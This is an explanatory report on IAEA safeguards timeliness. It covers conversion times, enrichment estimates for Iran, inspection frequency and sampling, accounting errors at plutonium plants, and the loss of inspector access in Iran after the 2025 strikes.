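Before that, however, the fuel had to cool until its radioactivity and heat had fallen enough for handling. The first Hanford fuel cooled for about 32 to 50 days. Fuel from power reactors stays in the reactor longer and becomes more radioactive, and operators usually let it cool for 180 days or more. The IAEA's definition of conversion time does not mention cooling. The wait matters if a state takes fuel straight from a reactor, but not if the fuel has been in storage for years.

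A state with a declared reprocessing plant might not need to build a secret one. The IAEA gives an example of a route to weapon material in which a state diverts used fuel, secretly reprocesses it in a declared plant and turns the plutonium into metal elsewhere.

Cochran was more concerned that the state would take plutonium the plant had already separated. He gave the example of a small plant that handles 80 tonnes of power-reactor fuel a year. About 1% of that fuel, or 800 kg, is plutonium. If the plant's books and measurements differ by 0.5% to 1%, 4 to 8 kg a year (half to one significant quantity) could go missing without exceeding the normal discrepancy.

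A plant ten times larger could lose a significant quantity this way every five to ten weeks, or in about a month by Cochran's own estimate. The diverted material would no longer be in irradiated fuel, so its conversion time would be one to three weeks. Cochran therefore wanted the IAEA to use this shorter range for used fuel in any state with a reprocessing plant of this size or larger.

### Uranium below 20%

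The widest range, three to twelve months, covers thorium and all uranium below 20%, from depleted uranium to material just under the limit. For uranium, most of the time goes on enrichment. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU), which depend on how much product the state wants and on the enrichment of the feed, the product and the tails. The number of days that enrichment takes is

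*t* = 365 × *W* / (*N* × *s*),

where *W* is the work required in SWU, *N* is the number of centrifuges, the spinning machines that do the enriching, and *s* is the work that one centrifuge does in a year.

Iran Watch used this method to estimate how quickly Iran could make fuel for five weapons at secret sites of different sizes, assuming the mix of centrifuge models Iran had installed before the strikes. The largest site in the estimate has 3,132 centrifuges, which together do about 14,300 SWU a year, or 39 a day.

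| Feed | Work for five weapons | 3,132 centrifuges | 1,566 centrifuges | 1,044 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 19,464 SWU | 496 days | 992 days | 1,535 days |
| Up to 5% | 5,987 SWU | 153 days | 305 days | 473 days |
| Up to 60% | 561 SWU | 15 days | 29 days | 45 days |

These are theoretical minimums for enrichment alone. They exclude the time to build the site, install the centrifuges, and turn the enriched uranium into metal parts.

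The table also shows that most of the enrichment work comes early. Enriching natural uranium to 5% takes about 70% of the work needed to reach weapon grade, and enriching it to 60% takes about 97%. The later stages take less work because the centrifuges have much less uranium to handle. Fuel for five weapons requires 22,425 kg of natural uranium, but only 2,136 kg of 5% material or 167 kg of 60% material.

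Iran Watch assumed that each weapon would take 20 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, which contains 18 kg of uranium-235. Five weapons would therefore take 90 kg of uranium-235, or 3.6 significant quantities. To allow comparison with the IAEA's figures, the times below are divided by 3.6 to give the time for one significant quantity. The row for 18% feed was calculated with the standard formula for separative work, keeping Iran Watch's other assumptions.

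| Feed | Enrichment time, 3,132 centrifuges | Enrichment time, 1,044 centrifuges | IAEA conversion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 138 days | 426 days | 3–12 months |
| Up to 5% | 42 days | 131 days | 3–12 months |
| 18% | 14 days | 45 days | 3–12 months |
| Up to 60% | 4 days | 12 days | 1–3 weeks |

Among the rows that share the IAEA's range of three to twelve months, the longest time is about 30 times the shortest. The product comes out of the centrifuges as a gas, so the state also needs one to three weeks to turn it into metal parts. With the larger plant, it could finish in seven to nine weeks from 5% feed or three to five weeks from 18% feed, both less than the IAEA's minimum of three months. With the smaller plant and natural uranium, it would need more than a year. Only some combinations of feed and plant fall inside the IAEA's range, and the range alone is not enough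 to identify them.

A state with plenty of feed can enrich uranium even faster. Cochran calculated that making one significant quantity from 4% uranium, a typical enrichment for power-reactor fuel, takes 1,769 SWU if the state extracts most of the uranium-235. If the state leaves much more of it in the tails, the work falls to 894 SWU, but the feed rises from 622 kg to 1,144 kg. This would cut the enrichment time at the larger of the plants above from 45 days to 23.

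Better centrifuges also shorten the time. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) compares two Iranian models in a plant with 3,000 machines. Starting from natural uranium, the older IR-2m would take at least four months to make fuel for one weapon, and the IR-6 about two and a half. Lincy and Milhollin also estimate that the centrifuges in Iran's declared plants just before the strikes could have turned uranium enriched to 60% into fuel for five weapons within about a week. These estimates assume that the machines run continuously without faults, and Lincy and Milhollin expected the actual times to be longer.

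The IAEA's upper limit of a year may partly reflect an older technology. Gaseous diffusion plants, which enriched uranium before centrifuges replaced them, take months to reach full production after switching to a different product. Centrifuge plants take hours, according to a review by the physicist Marvin Miller that Cochran quotes. A state that seized its own diffusion plant would have waited months for its first high enriched uranium.

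Cochran considered the upper end of the range too long and the lower end adequate, but he also concluded that a state with a small secret enrichment plant might need only weeks. The Iranian figures support that conclusion, since a plant of about 3,000 centrifuges fed with 5% uranium would finish in less than the IAEA's three months. They also show that a year can be too short an estimate for a state with few centrifuges and only natural uranium. An estimate for a particular state would have to start from its uranium stocks and centrifuges, which inspectors can verify only at the sites they know about.

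A state can also shorten its conversion time without diverting anything, because the NPT sets no upper limit on enrichment under inspection. Iran began enriching uranium to 60% at declared plants in April 2021, although this broke the limit it had accepted in a separate 2015 agreement. By May 2025, according to Lincy and Milhollin, it had 408.6 kg of it. Uranium at 60% is direct-use material, so the conversion time for that stock had fallen from 3–12 months to 1–3 weeks. Enriching it to 90% first at the declared plants would have added only days. The IAEA counts conversion time from the diversion, so its estimate for this stock excludes the four years Iran had already spent enriching it.

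## How conversion times set the frequency of inspections

The IAEA first uses conversion times to choose a detection time, which the 2001 edition of its glossary defines as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its detection. Detection time "should correspond approximately to estimated conversion times", except in states where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. The agency then sets a timeliness detection goal for each category of material, and inspectors visit often enough to meet it.

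| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated direct-use material, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Unirradiated direct-use material, as compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Irradiated direct-use material | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Indirect-use material | 3–12 months | One year |

Every goal is at least as long as the slowest conversion in its row, so a state that works quickly could finish its weapon parts before the inspectors are due, whatever material it starts with. For metal, even a slow conversion would take only a third of the one-month goal. If inspectors visited a store of plutonium metal on 1 March and the state removed 8 kg the next day, the parts would be ready between 9 and 12 March by the IAEA's estimate. The inspectors would return on 1 April, about three weeks after the parts were finished.

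The mismatch arises because the agency sets its goals by category, and it puts metal in the same category as oxides, mixtures and scrap. A month is about right for impure scrap, which might take three weeks to convert, but too long for metal. It is also too long for pure plutonium oxide, which Cochran thought a state could turn into weapon parts in about two weeks at most.

The conversion time leaves out transport and assembly, so a state with finished parts on 12 March would not yet have a weapon. It would also have to expect discovery within weeks, which might deter it from starting. But this protects less than the word "timely" suggests, because other governments would learn of the diversion when the state already had its parts, and would have little time left for diplomacy.

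More frequent visits would close the gap, but the agreements limit how much the agency may inspect. According to the 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary, routine inspection of a reactor or a sealed store may take no more than 50 person-days a year, where a person-day is up to eight hours of access by one inspector. That allows about four person-days per visit if visits are monthly. One inspector visiting every week would use 52 person-days, which is over the limit.

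Plants that process plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% have a larger inspection allowance of 30 × √*L* person-days a year, with a minimum of 450. *L* is the largest of the plant's inventory, yearly throughput and potential yearly output, in effective kilograms. A plant that handles 2,500 kg of plutonium a year could have 1,500 person-days, or about four inspectors every day of the year. The agreements allow continuous inspection at such plants, so the monthly interval matters most for stores and smaller sites.

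Another limit allows the agency only one routine inspection a year at the smallest sites, those that hold no more than 5 effective kilograms and handle no more than that in a year. For plutonium that means 5 kg, which is less than one significant quantity, but a state with two such sites could have 10 kg between them, which is more than one. For uranium enriched to exactly 20%, 5 effective kilograms is 125 kg, a full significant quantity, so the agency may be limited to one routine inspection a year for material with a timeliness goal of one month.

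### The two parts of the inspection goal

A state could divert a significant quantity of nuclear material all at once or a little at a time, and the IAEA's inspection goal has a component for each. The quantity component covers a whole accounting period, so it includes gradual removal. The timeliness component requires periodic checks to rule out an abrupt diversion of one significant quantity during the calendar year.

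Inspectors meet the quantity component mainly through the physical inventory. The operator stops to count and measure everything in the plant, and the inspectors check the result. The material unaccounted for is

MUF = P_B + X − Y − P_E,

where P_B is the inventory at the beginning of the period, X the material that came in, Y the material that left and P_E the inventory at the end. A plant that started with 120 kg of plutonium, received 300 kg, shipped 310 kg and now holds 109 kg has 1 kg unaccounted for.

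A material balance should show no discrepancy in a store of sealed, countable items, but it usually shows one in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because every measurement has some error. For a plant making plutonium fuel, the IAEA expects the error in a year's balance to have a standard deviation of about 0.5%. That is 1.5 kg on 300 kg, so a discrepancy of 1 kg would not by itself suggest a diversion.

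A full inventory is too disruptive to repeat every month. Between inventories, inspectors carry out what the agency calls interim inventory verification. They update the book figure from the operator's records since their last visit, then check whether that material is present. An abrupt diversion removes a large amount at once, so a quicker, rougher check may be enough to detect it.

Seals and cameras reduce the work on each visit. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, though it does not stop them from doing so. Inspectors who find the seal intact can rely on their earlier measurement. Many power reactors now run for longer than a year between refuellings, some for 18 months. If no refuelling falls in a calendar year, the inspectors check the rest of the fuel and rely on the seal on the reactor core. They verify the core when the operator next opens it.

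Cameras record what happens between visits, but the recordings don't shorten detection time until someone reviews them. If inspectors review the images once a month, they may discover a diversion three weeks after it happened, even if the images show the exact hour. Sending data directly to the IAEA can remove that delay. According to the agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), an annual report to its member states, it had recently approved routine remote transmission of data from power reactors in the United Arab Emirates.

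Detection involves resolving anomalies as well as finding them. Under the 2001 rules, the agency counted its goal as fully met only if it had also resolved, in good time, every anomaly involving a significant quantity or more. A broken seal or a refusal to admit inspectors could count as an anomaly, and either might have an innocent explanation. The days inspectors spend looking for that explanation add to the time before governments receive a warning.

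### How long a diversion goes unnoticed

The interval between visits is not the same as the time to detection, because inspectors may miss something. Suppose they come every *T* days, and each visit has a probability *p* of detecting a diversion that has already happened. A state that knows the dates will divert just after a visit. The inspectors next come after *T* days. With probability 1 − *p* they miss the diversion and it lasts another *T* days, and so on. The average time to detection is therefore

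*T* + (1 − *p*)*T* + (1 − *p*)²*T* + … = *T*/*p*.

For planning material checks, the IAEA's 2001 glossary gives 90% as a "high" detection probability and 20% as a "low" one. If inspectors visited every 30 days, a diversion would go undetected for an average of 33 days at the high probability and 150 days at the low one. Monthly visits therefore do not guarantee detection within a month. To cut the average to ten days, the upper end of the conversion-time range for metal, inspectors with a 90% chance of detection at each visit would have to come every nine days.

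The formula assumes that each visit is an independent chance to find the same diversion. This is reasonable if inspectors measure different items each time, but too optimistic if the state has hidden the loss in a way their instruments cannot detect, such as with a convincing dummy, because inspectors would then miss it on every visit.

Frequent checking also produces more false alarms. The agency usually accepts a chance of 5% or less that its statistical tests will indicate missing material when nothing is missing. If inspectors run one independent test a month at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With weekly tests it is 93%. The agency could avoid this by making each test less sensitive, but it would then miss more real diversions.

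### What random visits add

A fixed schedule gives the state a period in which it knows that nobody will come. Inspectors can take that away by choosing their dates at random. If visits occur at random at an average rate of *r* per day and each has a probability *p* of detecting the diversion, successful detections occur at a rate of *rp* per day. The chance of at least one within *t* days is then

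1 − exp(−*rpt*).

Suppose the agency wants a 90% chance of detecting a diversion within ten days, and *p* is 0.9. On a fixed schedule, it needs a visit every ten days, or three in 30 days. With random visits, it needs exp(−9*r*) = 0.1, which gives *r* = 0.256 visits a day, or about 7.7 in 30 days. It needs more visits when they are random because random dates bunch together and leave occasional long gaps.

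The following table gives the chance of detection for a state that diverts just after a visit.

| Days since the diversion | Fixed dates, 3 visits in 30 days | Random dates, 3 visits in 30 days on average | Random dates, 7.7 visits in 30 days on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 9% | 21% |
| 3 | 0% | 24% | 50% |
| 7 | 0% | 47% | 80% |
| 10 | 90% | 59% | 90% |
| 20 | 99% | 83% | 99% |

The random schedule requires two and a half times as many visits as the fixed one. It gives the agency the same 90% chance of detection by day ten, and a good chance of much earlier detection. By day seven, when a state that started with metal might have its first parts, the chance of detection is 80% under the random schedule and zero under the fixed one.

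The middle column may be the more useful comparison, since inspectors rarely have money for extra visits. Three random visits cost about the same as three fixed ones and give the same average time to detection, about 11 days. Random visits are less likely to meet a ten-day detection deadline but more likely to meet any earlier one. An agency that wants to be nearly certain of detection by a set date should fix its visits. If the state can finish converting the material before any deadline the agency can afford to meet, as it can with metal, random visits are better because the state can never count on a period without inspections.

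Random dates also make it harder to hide a loss. A state could borrow material from another plant for the day of an inspection, so that inspectors count the same material twice, but it would have to know the date or keep the borrowed material in place all the time. The IAEA can also inspect both plants at the same time.

How well inspections detect missing material depends on how much notice the state receives. For routine inspections, the agency normally gives at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere. Even if the agency picks the date at random, a week's notice gives the state time to borrow material to replace what is missing. The safeguards agreements therefore let the agency conduct some routine inspections without notice.

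The IAEA's 2022 glossary describes two schemes of this kind. At fuel fabrication plants, the operator sends its operating data to a "mailbox" in nearly real time, and inspectors arrive on random dates at short notice to compare the entries with the material. Because the operator must commit to figures before it knows whether anyone will check them, inspectors can check more than the material they find on the day. At centrifuge plants that declare enrichment of 5% or less, inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls at short notice a limited number of times, to look for missing uranium or for enrichment above the declared level. Operators accept this partly because it protects their technical secrets.

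### How many items to check

The probability *p* depends largely on how many items the inspectors measure when they arrive. Suppose a store has *N* items and the state has falsified *d* of them. If inspectors choose *n* items at random, each false item escapes the sample with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, so all *d* escape with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting this equal to *b*, the chance of failure that the inspectors will accept, gives

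*n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*d*)).

If ten of 1,000 items are false and the accepted failure rate is 5%, inspectors need to measure 259 items under the rule. The exact calculation, which assumes that inspectors do not measure the same item twice, gives 258. Measuring about a quarter of the store therefore gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one false item. The same rule would work for any large set of countable things, including the chips in an AI data centre.

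The significant quantity determines *d*. In the earlier example, with four empty 2 kg cans among 100, inspectors had to measure 16 cans for an even chance of finding an empty one. They need to measure 44 for the IAEA's high probability of 90%, and six for its low probability of 20%.

Inspectors can measure fewer cans per visit if they visit more often. They could reach a 90% chance of finding a diversion by measuring 44 cans in a single visit, or by measuring a fresh random sample of 18 cans on each of three visits, each with about a 55% chance of finding it. The three visits require 54 measurements instead of 44, and two more trips, but they give inspectors a better than even chance of finding the diversion on the first visit.

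The rule assumes that an inspector who measures a false item will recognise it. An empty can is easy to recognise, but the state could instead take 80 g from every can, which also adds up to 8 kg. Any sample would then include a false can, but the inspector's instrument would have to detect a 4% shortage. A quick test on many cans protects against emptied cans, and an accurate test on a few protects against skimmed ones, so a good plan includes both.

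### Longer intervals for states with nothing undeclared

The goals of one month, three months and one year assume that a state may have secret plants to convert diverted material. The IAEA came to think this assumption was too pessimistic for some states. After inspectors found undeclared nuclear activities in several states in the 1990s, the agency designed the additional protocol and adopted it as a model in 1997. Where the protocol is in force, the agency can look for signs of undeclared work across the whole country. If it finds no such signs and no sign of diversion, it may draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use.

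The agency first reached this conclusion in 1999. The 2001 glossary allowed longer detection times and timeliness goals in such states but gave no figures. The reasoning is that a state without a secret reprocessing plant would have to build one first, so it could not convert used fuel in one to three months. Inspectors can therefore inspect the fuel less often and spend the time checking that nobody is building such a plant.

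The IAEA counted 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol in force during 2024. It drew the broader conclusion for 75 of them, including Morocco for the first time. The agency infers this conclusion from a search that found nothing. If the search missed a secret plant, the agency will have lengthened the time between inspections in a state where conversion is quickest. The quality of the search therefore matters a great deal, but it is harder to measure than the chance that an inspector will find an empty can.

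### From material goals to plans for whole states

In the early 2000s the agency began to write a separate plan, called a State-level approach, for each state with the broader conclusion. At first it adapted these plans from standard ones for each type of plant. From 2011 it moved away from the standard plans and began with an acquisition path analysis, a study of how the state could obtain one significant quantity of weapon-usable metal. The analysis does not judge whether the state intends to do so.

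The glossary's definitions changed to match.

| Term | 2001 edition | 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion time | Guide to detection times where a state might have undeclared activities | Basis for timely detection under the Safeguards Criteria |
| Detection time | Longest time that may pass between diversion and detection | Time available to detect a step on an acquisition path |
| Timeliness detection goal | Defined, with the three intervals | Mentioned under the frequency of inspection |
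| Performance target | Set for each plant through its inspection goal | Set for each technical objective in a state's plan |

In states without a State-level approach, the IAEA still bases inspections mainly on the Safeguards Criteria, its older standard rules for each type of plant. The conversion times therefore remain in use, though they formally belong to that older system.

In the 2022 edition, the entry on frequency of inspection links the number of visits to "the IAEA timeliness detection goals for the nuclear material considered", except at the small sites limited to one visit a year. But the edition no longer includes the entry that defined those goals and gave the intervals, which can be found in the 2001 edition.

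The new definition changes when detection time can start. Suppose a state has used fuel but no reprocessing plant, and would need three years to build one in secret. Under the old definition, detection time started when the state took the fuel. Under the new one, building the plant is also a step on the path, so inspectors have three years to detect it. But if the state has already built the plant undetected, inspectors have only the few weeks or months after it takes the fuel.

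A performance target is the degree to which the plan must address a particular step. The glossary's example is a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period, so the calculation still uses quantity, probability and time. The agency now chooses them for each step in each state, whereas previously it applied the same figures to a material everywhere.

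This lets inspectors make up for a weak check on one step with a stronger check on another. Suppose a path has three steps, and the agency has a 50% chance of detecting the diversion, a 30% chance of detecting the secret reprocessing and a 20% chance of detecting the conversion to metal. If the chances are independent, the probability of detecting at least one step is

1 − (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8) = 72%.

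The result is only as reliable as the weakest estimate in it. The 50% might come from a sampling calculation like the one above, but nobody can draw a random sample of secret plants. For paths that include such plants, the agency assesses what a state is technically able to build, looks for signs of undeclared work from its headquarters and in the field, and investigates those it finds (Arno 2022, *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*). Any estimate of the chance that these steps succeed therefore rests largely on expert judgement.

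### Practice in 2025

The IAEA found that its analysts were not applying the new method consistently from state to state. In 2019 it began a project to correct this, and in 2024 it finished a revised procedure. Its 2025 report describes how the procedure works for states with the broader conclusion.

Analysts first estimate how long the state would need to complete each path. To keep these estimates consistent, experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the agency define a model secret plant, with a standard time for processing one significant quantity, and list the industry, equipment and knowledge a state would need to build and run it. The analysts also estimate how quickly the state could misuse the plants it has declared. They then class each path as near term if the state could complete it within two years, long term if it would need at least five, and medium term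 otherwise.

The agency sets a detection goal for each path, and sets it higher if the path is short or involves separated plutonium, high enriched uranium, enrichment or reprocessing. It uses this goal to derive performance targets for the individual steps, then decides which checks to carry out, how often and how thoroughly. One visit may serve several targets, and planners try to combine visits to plants that are close together.

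These classes are much coarser than the old goals. A state that could shape plutonium metal in ten days and one that would need 20 months to build a reprocessing plant are both in the near-term class. The agency can still treat them differently, because the detection goal also depends on the kind of material and the steps involved, and a performance target can include its own time limit. But the report's account of the procedure gives no fixed interval for any material, and the plans are internal documents. Outsiders could once compare a monthly goal with a conversion time of seven to ten days and object to the difference, but they lack the figures to do this for a state under the new procedure.

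By the end of June 2025, the agency had written or updated plans for 45 states under the revised procedure. For almost all of them, the expected number of visits and other field checks each year stayed the same or fell, and in a few it rose slightly. The agency says this is consistent with the need to stay within its existing resources. These counts do not show whether detection became quicker or slower, since fewer visits on random dates could deter a state more than a larger number on dates it knows. According to the report, better randomisation and more advanced technology are key to making the plans work.

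The older rules still matter for states outside this group. The agency is adapting the procedure for states that have an additional protocol but not the broader conclusion, and for states with no protocol. It is least able to rule out a secret plant in these states, so the original reason for the one-month goal is strongest there.

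## How timely detection has worked in practice

Inspectors can arrive on time and still be unable to tell whether anything is missing. This is hardest at reprocessing plants, where plutonium flows through tanks and pipes as a liquid and inspectors cannot count it item by item. The material unaccounted for (MUF) there is almost never zero, so inspectors have to decide how large a MUF is suspicious.

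### Measurement error at large plants

By Cochran's reckoning, a large reprocessing plant could lose a significant quantity (SQ) of plutonium every few weeks without exceeding its normal discrepancy. That estimate is rough, because even a loss smaller than the normal discrepancy has some chance of causing an alarm. In 1990 the physicist Marvin Miller made a more exact estimate for the Rokkasho plant in Japan, which would reprocess 800 tonnes a year. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the formula, which the IAEA itself used at the time:

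*E* = 3.29 × *σ* × *A*.

Here *E* is the smallest loss that inspectors can expect to detect, *σ* is the relative error of the measurements, and *A* is the amount of plutonium the plant processes between two physical inventories. The factor of 3.29 is twice 1.645. Inspectors must ignore any shortfall below 1.645 standard deviations to keep false alarms down to 5%, and a real loss must exceed that threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations for them to detect it 95% of the time.

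Miller's answer was 246 kg, or more than 30 SQs, for an error of 1% and one inventory a year. That figure implies a plant processing about 7,500 kg of plutonium a year. The table applies the same formula to shorter intervals and adds the chance of an alarm if exactly one SQ is missing.

| Time between inventories | Plutonium processed | Smallest loss detectable 95% of the time | Chance of an alarm if 8 kg is missing |
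|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 7,500 kg | 246 kg | 6% |
| One month | 620 kg | 21 kg | 36% |
| One week | 144 kg | 4.7 kg | Over 99% |

With a yearly inventory, a missing significant quantity raises the chance of an alarm only from 5% to 6%. Lyman argued that the agency should tolerate more false alarms, as people do at airports, but that would not solve the problem. Even if inspectors accepted a false alarm in half of all yearly balances, the smallest loss they could detect 95% of the time would be 123 kg.

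More frequent inventories help much more, but a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so an operator can't do one every week. Near-real-time accounting is meant to provide the benefit shown in the table's weekly row by using instruments to estimate how much plutonium is in the equipment while the plant runs. These estimates add errors to those in the table, so the real thresholds are higher.

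A state could also take the plutonium slowly. Taking 8 kg over a year would mean removing about 150 g a week, which no single weekly test would reveal. Adding up 52 weekly results helps if the errors are independent, because they partly cancel. The threshold for the year's total would then be about 34 kg, still about four SQs. If an instrument always reads slightly high, its errors do not cancel.

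The IAEA knew it could not detect the loss of one SQ at such plants. For a time it had a more relaxed target for them, the "accountancy verification goal", based on what instruments could detect. According to Lyman, the agency's revised criteria of 1991 omit the term. He suspects that dropping it helped hide how poor the measurements were, though others saw the change as a tightening of standards. The agency's expected error for a reprocessing plant was still 1% in 2001, the figure Miller had used.

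### Shortfalls at working plants

Lyman also collected cases in which operators could not account for plutonium.

| Plant | Plutonium unaccounted for | Explanation | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel plant at Tokai, Japan | About 69 kg by 1994 | Powder stuck inside the equipment | More than two years after the shortfall became public |
| Reprocessing plant at Tokai | 206 kg between 1977 and 2003 | Waste and radioactive decay, according to Japan, for all but 59 kg | Up to 26 years |
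| Fuel plant at Cadarache, France | An "unacceptable amount" in 2002 | Differences between measurements, and poorly documented old material | At least two years |
| Sellafield, United Kingdom | 29.6 kg in an audit published in 2005 | The operator denied that anyone had removed material | Not reported |

Lyman's complaint is that inspectors needed years to rule out diversion at these plants, when their goal was to detect a loss within a month. He does not claim that anyone diverted plutonium. At the Tokai fuel plant, the operator's instrument for measuring the stuck powder had an error of about 15%, or about 10 kg on 69 kg. The IAEA therefore could not exclude the loss of an SQ, even if the powder accounted for all the missing plutonium. It wanted the operator to cut open the sealed boxes that held the equipment and measure the powder directly. The operator refused until a campaign group made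 the dispute public, then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment.

The most serious case involving near-real-time accounting was a leak at Thorp, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield. In 2001 the operator, BNFL, and officials of Euratom, the European inspectorate, had described the plant's accounting system as "fully operational". A pipe later began to leak into the building, next to one of the tanks where the operator measured incoming material. About 190 kg of plutonium escaped from the pipe over nine months, an average of more than two SQs a month. The plant's safeguards staff noticed an anomaly only after eight months, and confirming the leak took another month. BNFL then said in its own review that the accounting system was not designed to track material in anything close to real time.

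The safeguards staff at Thorp noticed the problem before the safety instruments revealed it. The case is weak evidence about surveillance, the other part of the IAEA's method, because the plutonium never left the building. Cameras and seals meant to detect removal had nothing to record. A state that wanted to use the plutonium would have to remove it, which is why INFCIRC/153, the template for safeguards agreements, includes surveillance as an "important complementary" measure.

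Surveillance can make up for poor measurement only if inspectors watch every route out of a plant, including those that material normally takes. Waste is the hardest to check, because a camera can show a drum leaving the plant but not how much plutonium is inside. Japan attributed 106 kg of its 206 kg shortfall to liquid waste and 12 kg to the metal casings of the fuel, but Lyman doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely.

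Rokkasho was supposed to have the best safeguards system available. Its designers named "open and full cooperation" between the IAEA, Japan and the operator as the most important reason for their success. Lyman replied that such a system would probably fail in a hostile state, where safeguards matter most. He added that the agency shares its laboratory at the site with the operator to save money, which creates an opportunity for tampering. By 2005 he had seen no claim that the plant could meet the IAEA's detection goals. Instruments may have improved since then, but to detect the loss of one SQ from a single yearly balance, a plant of this size would need a measurement error of about 0.03%, a thirtieth of the 2001 figure.

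### What the agency stopped publishing

For many years the IAEA's annual Safeguards Implementation Report to member states showed how often the agency met its own goals. Heinonen (2017), a former head of the agency's safeguards department, compared the reports for 2000, 2010 and 2015 in *A return to transparent safeguards reporting*. The table shows how many plants fully met each goal, with the 2010 figures totaled across all groups of states with comprehensive agreements.

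| Type of plant | Quantity goal, 2000 | Timeliness goal, 2000 | Combined objectives, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | 158 of 182 | 155 of 182 | 178 of 194 |
| Reprocessing | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 7 of 8 |
| Enrichment | 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 11 of 14 |
| Conversion and fuel fabrication | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 | 41 of 52 |
| Other | 109 of 119 | 105 of 119 | 218 of 235 |

The 2000 report also gave separate figures for plants with plutonium or high enriched uranium, the most sensitive material. The agency fully met its timeliness goals at 85% of these plants and partly met them at another 7%. It counted the goals as partly met if inspectors had done the required checks in more than 70% of the intervals, so where checks were monthly, inspectors could miss three in a year.

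By 2010 the agency had merged the quantity and timeliness results into one figure and no longer reported separately on direct-use material. A reader could see that 11 plants making or converting fuel had missed their objectives, but not whether the inspectors had come late or measured too little. The 2015 report listed inspections, visits and days of work, but didn't report whether the inspectors had met their goals.

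Some of this followed from the move to State-level approaches, which do not apply the same target to every plant. Heinonen partly accepted that reason, but the agency's internal guidelines still set minimum goals for quantity and timeliness, so it had results to report. He wanted the agency to publish those results again in a form that protected states' confidential information.

Even in the fuller figures, the agency counted a goal as met when inspectors had carried out the work in its criteria, although that work could not always detect the loss of one SQ. For example, three of the four reprocessing plants fully met their quantity goal in 2000, when the expected error was still 1%. Heinonen points out that a missed goal is not evidence of diversion either. The results were useful mainly for showing whether inspectors kept to their schedule. Cochran wrote in 2005 that they often did not,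 because the agency was short of resources and member states resisted more frequent inspections.

### Iran since June 2025

The inspection schedule in Iran broke down in June 2025. Until then, inspectors had visited the country's plants almost every day. On 12 June the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspections when the bombing started, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

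The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a report by Director General Rafael Grossi to the Board, reports that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, and the agency estimated the other 8 kg from the plants' operating records. If the whole stock was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten SQs. Iran had added 32 kg since mid-May, so it was producing most of an SQ each month.

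On 30 July 2025 the agency wrote to Iran that its goal for detecting the diversion of one SQ of high enriched uranium was one month, and that verification was therefore overdue. The agency was still using the old interval, at least for this purpose, three years after leaving the interval's definition out of the glossary. By November it had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the uranium, meaning it could no longer rely on earlier measurements and would have to establish again what Iran had and where.

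Iran let inspectors into some of the plants that the bombing had missed, including the Bushehr power station and a research reactor in Tehran. An agreement signed in Cairo in September 2025 set out how they might return to the others, but Iran ended it on 20 November. In February 2026, Iran told the agency that continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Later that month the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency stopped its inspections a second time. According to Grossi's report of 4 June, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (IAEA, 2026), inspectors had since returned only to Bushehr.

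The latest report is dated 13 November 2026, 17 months after the inspections stopped. The goal is one month, so verification was 16 months overdue. Grossi wrote that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency did not know where the 440.9 kg was or what state it was in, and could not locate another 8,599.6 kg of uranium at lower enrichments.

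None of this shows that Iran has diverted anything. Grossi said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the stock had not moved, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Satellite pictures from early 2026 showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Esfahan where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium, but they could not show what the vehicles carried.

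Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Esfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, because the bombing began before they could visit. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds uranium, and by November 2026 it was "increasingly concerned", according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021. Iran Watch estimates that if Iran made only 10% more centrifuges than it installed between February 2021 and May 2025, it would have more than 1,300 to spare, enough for a small secret plant.

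The agency knew at once that it could not see Iran's uranium, and told the Board. It could not tell whether the stock was buried under rubble or Iran had moved it to a secret plant. Detection goals are set on the assumption that inspectors have access, which only the state can grant. A refusal is a warning sign, but a weak one when the state can cite bombing as the reason.

### Detection and useful warning

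If inspectors had full access and accurate instruments, governments might still learn of a diversion too late. The time they have left to act is

*W* = *C* + *S* − *D*,

where *C* is the conversion time, *S* the time the state needs for assembly and later steps, and *D* the time between diversion and detection. The warning is useful only if *W* is longer than governments need to respond.

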